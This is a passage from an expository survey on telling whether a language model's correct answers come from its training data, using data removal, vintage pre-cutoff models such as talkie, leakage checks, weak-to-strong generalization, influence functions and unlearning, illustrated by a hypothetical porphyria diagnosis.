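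Rathi and Radford tried removing whole documents and removing only the medical tokens within them. For the largest model, removing tokens raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing documents raised it only to that of a model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. This may be partly because documents about other subjects contain useful medical fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. Similarly, a filter that judges whole documents could keep a memoir or a court report that mentions porphyria in passing.

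The filtering also became more effective as the models grew. If larger models were working out the missing medical knowledge from biology, one would expect the filtering to become less effective. The result is evidence against much inference of this kind, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents to keep out a sensitive area of biology. The filtered models largely lacked knowledge of that area, but their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

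Retraining a model without the documents about a field is a good way to show that its knowledge of the field depends on text about it. This provides much less evidence about the source of a single answer because, as with Yang's forget-closure, it also removes the facts the model would need to infer that answer.

### What the searches missed

Two of the teams checked whether the documents they had matched were relevant. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of theirs and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample, and the share ranged from 9.8% to 61.3% depending on the questions and the search method. These figures show how much of the removed text was irrelevant. Neither team measured how much relevant text the search left in, which is what the hospital needs to know.

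Misra and Mahowald could estimate how many examples their search missed because the construction they studied has a fixed form. In a sample they annotated by hand, the search found 17 of 18 examples. They removed 2,448 examples from the corpus and, at that rate, would have missed about 144, which makes their test with 300 "missed" examples cautious.

Facts are much harder to search for. Oji and colleagues listed two forms of Einstein's name and five Persian variants of the word for physics, which gave ten combinations for one fact. They also had to list every correct answer, because listing cosmology but not physics as Stephen Hawking's field would have left in sentences about Hawking and physics. They left out subjects such as Iran, China and Samsung because filtering out a handful of names like these would have deleted about 6% of the corpus. Porphyria is rare enough to remove, but doctors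 often shorten "acute intermittent porphyria" to AIP, which also stands for autoimmune pancreatitis. Searching for AIP would delete text about the wrong disease, but some sources on porphyria would be missed without it.

The models in the removal experiments are also small, at 7 billion parameters or fewer. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answer more questions about rarely mentioned facts, so a few relevant documents missed during removal could help them more. Larger models may also be better at combining scattered facts. Either effect would let them keep more correct answers after a removal, so a high survival rate would be even harder to interpret in a large model than in these small ones.

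## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

A *time-limited model*, which the AI researcher Owain Evans calls a "vintage" model, is trained only on text written before a chosen date. The experiments that removed particular facts all relied on a search for the relevant documents, and such searches miss some. Selecting text by date doesn't require a search. If the cutoff is 1913, the training data contains no textbook, paraphrase or translation about later discoveries, and no output from a teacher model trained on one. If the model gives a correct answer about a later discovery, that answer can't have come from its training data, provided no later text was included by mistake.

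The training cutoff has to come before a discovery's first publication, which may be long before anyone recognises its importance. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900. A model trained on everything printed before 1900 might seem to have worked out the laws independently, when Mendel's paper was in its training data.

Asking a modern model to reason as if it were 1904 would be far cheaper than training one only on older text, but the model may just remember what happened next. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival theories, such as Lorentz's and Einstein's, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time when the researchers disguised them, and guessing would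 give 50%. The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging. However, the names also helped with two episodes that the researchers had constructed themselves (83% correct with the names shown, 25% with them disguised). The model presumably couldn't remember those, so the names themselves may have contained hints.

A date cutoff would not help the hospital much. Doctors had described acute porphyria by 1889, so the cutoff would have to be earlier, and a model trained only on text that old would lack most of the biochemistry it needed to infer the diagnosis, just as it would after the removal of Yang's forget-closure. Vintage models can, however, test the hospital's larger hope that a model can work out something no specialist has written down.

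### talkie and its modern twin

The largest vintage model with public results is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how the researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to that date. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

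The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The researchers suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from the subjects covered in old text and partly from bad scanning. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin is therefore a useful but imperfect control for missing knowledge, because its training text also differs in quality, style and subject.

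To see whether the cutoff had worked, the researchers measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

surprise = −log₂ P(description) ÷ length of the description in bytes,

where P is the probability the model assigns to the text. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with a different list of events. On their list, talkie's average surprise was 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.61 after it. A modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat over time. This is good evidence that talkie has read little about later decades, but an average over thousands of events would hardly move if a few later documents had slipped in.

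Levine and colleagues also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python. They showed the models a few example programs, then gave them 100 attempts at a new problem. Vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct solutions were all either single lines or small changes to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus.

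The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, and if the cutoff held, the model can't have copied the program from its training text. But a model that made the right change in only one attempt out of fifty would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Counting how often the model made the right change, and how often it made pointless ones, would be more informative than the single success.

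The team planned to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in summer 2026, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. In mid-September the team's page still described it as a plan, and *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, used the 13-billion-parameter version that month.

### Could a model have found general relativity?

In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, transcribed in its *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a much harder test. He suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of whether an AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities, and thought a system that could pass it was still a few years away.

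The choice of 1911 matters a great deal. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) scores theories by how well they fit the principles that physicists had already accepted. General relativity looks very implausible under the physics of 1900, but it fits almost perfectly with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Under special relativity, Newton's theory of gravity breaks at least two principles because its force acts instantly at any distance.

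By 1911 Einstein had also published part of the answer. The equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, appeared in a German review article in 1907. A model trained on that article would start with the central idea of general relativity and would have to work out the rest, including some very difficult mathematics. Success would still be astonishing, but it would not show that the model had come up with the equivalence principle.

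Michael Hla used an earlier cutoff in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), training a model called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites the project as an attempt at this kind of test. Hla gave the model experimental evidence that later led physicists to new theories. The model failed on some problems, but its answers on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, were partly right.

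When a model trained only on text from before a discovery gives a partly right answer, the result is hard to interpret. Einstein's 1905 proposal that light delivers energy in separate packets drew on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. A model with a 1900 cutoff could learn of them only from the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt knows which measurements turned out to matter. A model that answers that light comes in particles might also be repeating Newton's theory, which appears in pre-1900 text. An answer that connects the energy of each packet to the colour of the light would be more convincing, since Newton's theory doesn't supply that connection.

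### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that no language model could pass Hassabis's test, however much it had read. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. *Induction* draws a rule from many cases. *Abduction* proposes a new cause or rule to explain a surprising result.

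Zahavy then argues by elimination that Einstein must have used abduction. Induction needs data, and Einstein had very little that contradicted Newton. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein couldn't rely on deduction either, because he still had to find the premises. Zahavy holds that Einstein managed abduction by imagining physical experiences, and that language models can't do the same because they have only text. The paper proposes giving AI systems a model of the physical world in which they can simulate such experiences.

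According to the news site The Decoder, Zahavy concedes in the paper that language models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. A model could therefore make the porphyria diagnosis even without a source that linked the symptoms to the disorder. Zahavy also accepts that a language model could probably derive the rest of general relativity from Einstein's premises. AI proofs of open mathematical problems don't refute the argument either, to the extent that they count as deduction.

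The best reply is to the claim about physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026) point out in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* that Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900 without imagining any bodily experience. He took Ludwig Boltzmann's method for counting arrangements of atoms and applied it to energy divided into discrete units. If Planck could do this with equations, the lack of a body or a simulated world can't rule out every such discovery.

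They are less reliable on the history when they argue that Planck had no data to generalise from. Planck found the radiation formula in October 1900 by fitting new measurements made in Berlin, and then looked for a way to derive it. But this strengthens the reply, because a celebrated discovery then combined published measurements with a published method, which is much closer to what a language model might do.

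Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This shows that general relativity can be reached without Einstein's thought experiments. However, Feynman's derivation starts from quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1911, so it wouldn't help a model in Hassabis's test.

Balani and Panda think language models lack a physical consequence for being wrong, which would force a system to abandon a failing rule. As support, they cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while their outputs became hardly more uncertain. This suggests that the models didn't detect their own mistakes. The results don't rule out models proposing a new hypothesis, especially if an outside experiment revealed their mistakes.

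### Later text in the training data

A cutoff works only if the texts are dated correctly, and none of the larger vintage models has a perfectly clean corpus. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though they had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases. Later text can still enter through wrong catalogue dates, or through new introductions and footnotes in old books. The researchers also found that modern AI systems, which transcribe old pages more accurately than conventional software, sometimes insert modern facts.

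Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to their sources. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, yet one version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A likely source was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The library catalogue dated each volume by the year the series began, 1789, so volumes from the 1960s or later passed the filter. In the same way, the model probably learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. The researchers could look for these sources because they had the whole corpus. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel argues that nobody can verify that a model's finding is new if its training data can't be searched, and this applies to old text as much as to the web.

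They also measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it gave some accurate detail that was not in the question. The science questions come from a set of hard multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Science questions right | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled |
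|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The science scores are for the models before fine-tuning, and the recall scores are for versions fine-tuned to answer questions.

The last column is weak evidence against leakage, because the models also fail to recall nearly half, or in some cases most, of the events that their training text could cover. A weak model can be trained on some text from after the cutoff and show little sign of it. The same few documents will matter more as models get better at recalling what they have read.

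Even a small chance of a leak can also spoil an impressive result. Suppose an experimenter is 99% sure that the corpus contains nothing about general relativity. Suppose also that the model would state the theory half the time if it had read a leaked account, and one time in a thousand if it had to work it out. By Bayes' rule, as in the hospital case, a correct statement of the theory should lower the experimenter's confidence that there was no leak from 99% to about 17%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the first step after a success should be to search the corpus for that discovery. This search is easier than usual because the vocabulary of a later theory often didn't exist before the cutoff.

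### Help from people and models that know the answer

Knowledge from after the cutoff can also enter a model after pretraining. A vintage model needs fine-tuning before it can hold a conversation, and most ready-made examples come from modern people or AI. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Then they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the ones it preferred. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. After the process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots.

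Claude could have acted as a teacher model and passed on later knowledge, but there is little sign in the recall figures that this happened on a large scale. Fine-tuning raised talkie's recall of events before 1931 about sixfold, from 8.8% to 53.3%, and its recall of later events only threefold, from 0.3% to 0.9%. This pattern would be expected if fine-tuning mainly helped talkie recall what it had already learned from its training text. But the test covers historical events, so it could miss a preference for certain scientific ideas passed from the judge to the model.

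Luo and colleagues more strictly limited the answers in their fine-tuning data to words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Any numbers also had to come from the passage. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, which was fine-tuned on answers written freely by modern models. However, a modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, which human reviewers then checked for later knowledge.

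Hindsight is harder to remove from prompts than from training data. Someone who wants a model to find general relativity will probably mention Mercury's orbit, the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, and the speed of light. A physicist in 1911 had to pick these out from hundreds of other puzzles. A fairer prompt would include puzzles that led nowhere and explanations that people took seriously at the time, such as an undiscovered planet near the Sun that disturbed Mercury's orbit. The experimenter could also replace the crucial observations with irrelevant ones and run the prompt again. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't inferring it from those observations.

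Graders also have hindsight, so one who knows Einstein's theory may read it into a vague remark about gravity and motion. Fixing the marking rules in advance would help, as would mixing the model's answers with wrong theories from the period so that graders can't tell which are the model's.

### What a failure means

So far, the failures of vintage models are weak evidence of what larger models could do. In Luo and colleagues' tests, GPT-1900 scored no better than guessing on science questions for schoolchildren, so it would have failed to find quantum theory whether or not language models can make such discoveries. Talkie, the strongest of the three vintage models, got about a third of those questions right, compared with just over half for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Part of this gap arises because the tests are written in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a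 test of everyday common sense in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

The supply of old text also limits how large a vintage model can usefully be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model's failures would be more informative, but it would still be far behind current models.

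Researchers can avoid this limit by choosing a recent cutoff and testing modern models on discoveries made after it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched a target from data newer than the model's cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training set appeared only once. Their explanation is that if many facts in a sample appear just once, many others probably haven't appeared at all, and a model trained on the sample will assign more probability to statements it has never seen.

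Some of those statements will be true and others false. Suppose that each plausible but unseen statement has a probability between α and β of being true. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries ÷ expected plausible falsehoods ≤ β/(1 − β).

If each candidate has a 5% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, nineteen false candidates for each true one. In any date-limited test, a correct answer that no source contains may be a lucky guess, so anyone who reports one striking success also needs to report how many other answers the model gave.

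Recent cutoffs have their own problems. A developer's stated date may differ from when the training text actually ends. The discoveries being tested are also much smaller than general relativity. A new chemical formula, for example, may differ only slightly from a known one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) instead tests current models on invented physics. As with "City 50337", no document can contain the answer, so cutoff dates don't matter, even for the largest models.

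## Training with no expert answers at all

Date cutoffs and invented facts keep the answers to particular questions out of the training data. Other experiments train without any expert answers, using either the rules of a game or labels that come only from a weak labeller.

### Go and chess without human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict moves from games between strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, described in *Nature* in October 2017, started from random play and was trained without any human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search used these to look ahead and choose a move. The rules determined the winner of each game. Training then adjusted the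 network to predict the search's choices and the winner, which made the next search stronger.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. The match against Master is more informative because Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but it does show that a program could reach that level without them.

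AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, yet it rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play. DeepMind applied the same method to chess under the name AlphaZero, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the trained network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. So a close match between a model's answer and something people have written doesn't prove that the model copied it. We can rule out copying for AlphaZero, but a language model that has read the text in question may have either copied the answer or worked it out independently.

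Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated its preferred lines of play from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four then did better on new puzzles. With so few players, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. Still, the result is some evidence that a program can acquire knowledge with no human source and that experts can then learn it.

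Training without expert answers is simplest in games, because the rules determine who won. A program can generate millions of games, each with a correct result, without anyone knowing the best moves. At the hospital, a urine test can confirm porphyria whatever the nurses believe, but each result requires a real patient and someone who thinks to order the test. Without such results, the hospital has to train on the nurses' labels.

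### A strong model with weak labels

Burns and colleagues put GPT-4 in much the same position as the hospital's model when they fine-tuned it on a weaker model's labels. This can produce *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which the strong model, or student, outperforms its labeller. They measured the effect as

share of gap recovered = (student − labeller) ÷ (ceiling − labeller),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the nurses were right 60% of the time, the model 75% and the ceiling 90%, the model would have recovered half the gap.

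Results were much better on language tasks than on other tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest labellers, but sometimes more than 40% when the labeller was nearly as strong as the student.

The researchers list pretraining leakage as a limitation, and it makes even the good results hard to interpret. They think GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions similar to those in one of their tests. Likewise, the nurses' labels in the hospital might teach the model only to answer with a diagnosis, while a textbook in its pretraining data supplied the word "porphyria".

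Correct answers can also influence an experiment through the researchers' choices. On language tasks, stopping training when the student scored best against correct labels raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method. They still checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. An experiment with no expert answers should exclude them from these decisions as well as from the training data.

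Yao and colleagues' snapshots give some idea of how much pretraining the effect needs. They used 154 snapshots of Pythia and 317 of another model, each with about 7 billion parameters, and took labels from models with about 1 billion. The students had to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. With roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots, the students failed to surpass the labeller. Pythia's developers saved many snapshots very early, so these 15 cover less than 3% of its training.

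The accuracy with which a simple classifier could read the right judgement from a snapshot's internal activity predicted success better than the snapshot's pretraining loss did. That suggests pretraining arranges information so that a model can learn the right distinction even from poor labels. But judging helpfulness hardly depends on rare facts, so the result is little evidence about porphyria. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge theoretical work in which, under particular assumptions, the effect arises without pretraining.

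### An image model that had never seen a label

Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment with images to test for the effect without pretraining leakage. The labeller was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that teaches a network to represent different views of the same picture in similar ways. DINO doesn't use labels, so neither student had seen any during pretraining.

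AlexNet labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers left the DINO networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, which assigns categories by weighting the features the network has computed. They trained the classifiers on 40,000 photographs and tested them on another 10,000. AlexNet labelled about 56.6% of the photographs correctly.

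| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed their labeller. Suppose AlexNet mistakes an otter for a seal. If DINO represents that photograph much like others that AlexNet correctly labelled as otters, the student can still label it an otter. No training source gave the right label for that photograph, so the answer counts as a modest new inference.

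Some expert knowledge entered indirectly. AlexNet had learned its categories from labels that people had checked, so its correct labels depended on their knowledge. DINO's developers also trained it on ImageNet photographs, which people had collected category by category, so the choice of photographs may have made the categories easier to find. Neither source gave the students the correct label for a photograph that AlexNet got wrong.

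The more serious limitation for the hospital is that the student can learn a category only if AlexNet is right about it some of the time. If AlexNet had never used the word "otter", the linear classifier would have had no examples of that category to learn from, and the student would have got every otter wrong. The nurses never wrote "porphyria", so a student trained on their labels could not name that disease, though it could correct their occasional mistakes about appendicitis.

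### How errors cancel out

A student can correct its labellers without learning anything that they didn't know. Suppose three nurses answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has appendicitis. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

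The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any single nurse. The advantage grows with more nurses, as long as each is right more than half the time.

| Number of nurses | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
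| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

In the last column, where most nurses get the question wrong, adding nurses makes the majority answer less accurate. Adding more has no effect if they all make the same mistakes.

A model can learn to give the majority answer without anyone counting votes. If 60% of the labels for a certain kind of case are "appendicitis", a well-trained model gives that answer a probability of about 60%. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often a model gives something other than its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it answers "appendicitis" 60% of the time. Near zero, it gives that answer every time, as a majority vote would. Zhang and colleagues prove that when all the experts answer the same kinds of question equally often, a model that perfectly imitates the mixture can't beat the best expert at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average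 of the experts' scores.

The results from their chess models mostly fit this account. Each model learned from games on the website Lichess between players rated up to a set limit, with higher ratings for stronger players. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, so fewer of their mistakes cancel out. Moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose.

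Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The researchers compare this to removing the occasional blunders of an otherwise reasonably good player.

Majority voting can't be the whole explanation, because by about the sixteenth move nearly every position is absent from the training data. The model has to generalise from other positions to what the players in the data would probably do. It still plays the kind of move they would choose, but more consistently. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

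Burns and colleagues found a similar difference between random and systematic errors in labels for science questions. They compared two equally accurate sets of labels. In one, they flipped correct labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. The other came from a labeller that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. That student improved very little. The nurses' mistake about porphyria is also systematic, because the same symptoms lead to the same wrong diagnoses, a pattern that a model can easily learn.

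In the main experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their labellers' mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but the labellers were small language models. The researchers warn that future models may be much better at imitating human errors, because so much of their training data comes from people.

### Answers that no labeller knew

The simulated experts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* write about entities that don't exist, which makes it possible to separate error averaging from new inference without pretraining leakage. Abreu and colleagues call averaging "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection", where the model learns which expert to follow on each subject. In their selection experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about facts within its expertise. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect,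 far higher than any one expert's, but its answers were inherited, since some expert had stated each of them.

"Skill generalization", their third category, covers answers that no expert knew. The researchers tested this with the two-hop questions on which the model scored 34% without writing out the intermediate fact. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the entity that most often appears with the second relation, would score 20%, so at most 14 points are good evidence that the model combined facts from different experts. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added up to 80,000 examples of combined facts that single experts did know. Rewording the separate facts in varied ways raised it by another 3 points. This experiment is much closer than error averaging to what the hospital hopes for, although the facts were far simpler than medicine and the model saw a great many worked examples.

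Weak labels can also help a model learn to handle hard cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes training examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard pattern that only the student can learn. The labeller uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student learns that the hard pattern goes with the same label. The student can then label examples that contain only the hard pattern.

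Suppose the nurses had recognised porphyria whenever a patient's urine was strikingly dark, and missed it otherwise. Many of the patients they recognised would also have had low blood sodium and other signs that the nurses didn't connect with the disease. The model could learn that combination of signs from the labelled patients and use it to correctly diagnose others whose urine looked normal. It could therefore diagnose patients the nurses would have missed, without a textbook or averaging.

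In a simulation with artificial data, Shin and colleagues found that the student performed poorly when few examples contained both patterns. As the share of these examples grew, its accuracy approached that of a model trained on correct labels. They also found that the effect followed the number of such examples in real datasets, but some of the students there were pretrained models, so leakage remains possible. The explanation doesn't cover the original hospital case, because the nurses missed porphyria every time and so produced no correctly labelled example to learn from.

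### Finding the labels that matter

A hospital that thinks all its labellers are weak may be wrong about one of them. For example, one nurse might have worked with a specialist, and a few dozen of that nurse's labels might account for most of the model's success on some other disease. The model's correct answers would then come from the nurse's knowledge, and the hospital could only discover this by measuring the influence of individual labels.

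Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a *reward model*'s performance on a small set of trusted examples. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use it to steer a chatbot. The researchers tested the method on two versions of a set of 15,000 choices. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one version to favour longer replies, and 4.17% in the other to favour flattering ones.

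The method ranked a flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. Comparable statistical methods reached about 60%. The researchers then applied the method to the original, unflipped dataset and had people check the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful. The checkers judged 47 of these wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the top-ranked labels right, so a high rank is a reason to check a label rather than proof that it's wrong.

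When Min and colleagues reversed the labels that the method ranked as harmful and retrained the model, its accuracy on the trusted examples improved. This is limited confirmation, because they had used the same kind of trusted examples to choose which labels to reverse. They also simulated an expert who labelled 432 pairs of replies and a non-expert who labelled 8,218. The two gave different weight to qualities such as correctness and length. Adjusting the non-expert's weights with the influence scores raised the two labellers' agreement by 15.8%.

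The method still needs experts to supply the trusted examples. About 50 were enough to detect the biased labels, but they had to resemble the training data. With examples from a different dataset, the success rate fell from 80% to 62%. A hospital could probably get a specialist to diagnose 50 patients, but nobody could supply trusted examples for a problem that no human can solve.

The scores also compare only the labels used in fine-tuning, so if a chapter on porphyria in the pretraining data had supplied the diagnosis, it would not appear in the ranking.

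## Substitutes for full retraining: unlearning and removable parts

If a chapter in the pretraining data supplied the porphyria diagnosis, only the company that built the model could retrain it without that chapter, and few companies would spend that much to settle one hospital's question. Two cheaper approaches are meant to produce roughly the same model as retraining would. *Unlearning* edits a finished model so that it behaves as if chosen data had been absent. In the other approach, a developer builds the model from parts trained on separate data, then switches off a part to see what the model can do without that data.

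### Editing a finished model

Most unlearning methods run training partly in reverse. They take a *forget set*, such as questions whose answer is porphyria, and change the parameters to make those answers less likely. A *retain set* of other material limits the damage. The quantity to minimise is

forgetting term + λ × loss on the retain set,

where the forgetting term falls as the unwanted answers become less likely, and λ sets the balance. This takes far less computation than pretraining. But the formula only penalises giving the answer, and a model can stop giving an answer while keeping the knowledge behind it.

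Yang's test would use unlearning to remove the forget-closure of a known result from a model, which must then derive the result again. Yang suggests starting with results that a computer can check, such as a theorem in the proof checker Lean or the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. Before the test, the experimenter should ask the model for the result in other words, look for traces of it in the model's internal activity, and see whether a little fine-tuning brings it back.

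Yang would take success as evidence that the model can construct knowledge rather than retrieve it, and failure as evidence of a limit of current systems. The first conclusion is sound if the checks rule out leftover knowledge, but failure proves little if the model has also lost the facts it needed.

### Can models reinvent known algorithms?

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran something close to Yang's test. They chose 20 well-known algorithms and three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they fine-tuned a model to decline questions about it, then rewarded the model for readable answers that disclosed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit matched to the algorithm's speed. The model could run code, and after a failed submission another copy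 of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without hints.

| Algorithm | Purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Find the run of numbers with the largest sum | 96.1 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest route through a network | 55.5 | 8.6 | 88.3 |
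| Prim | Connect a network at the lowest cost | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Find a word in a text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strassen | Multiply matrices in fewer steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 20 | | 30.1 | 6.6 | 35.2 |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms, including the one Yang had suggested, were not recovered by any model. The algorithms the models did recover tended to be simpler. With step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma recovered all 20 at least once.

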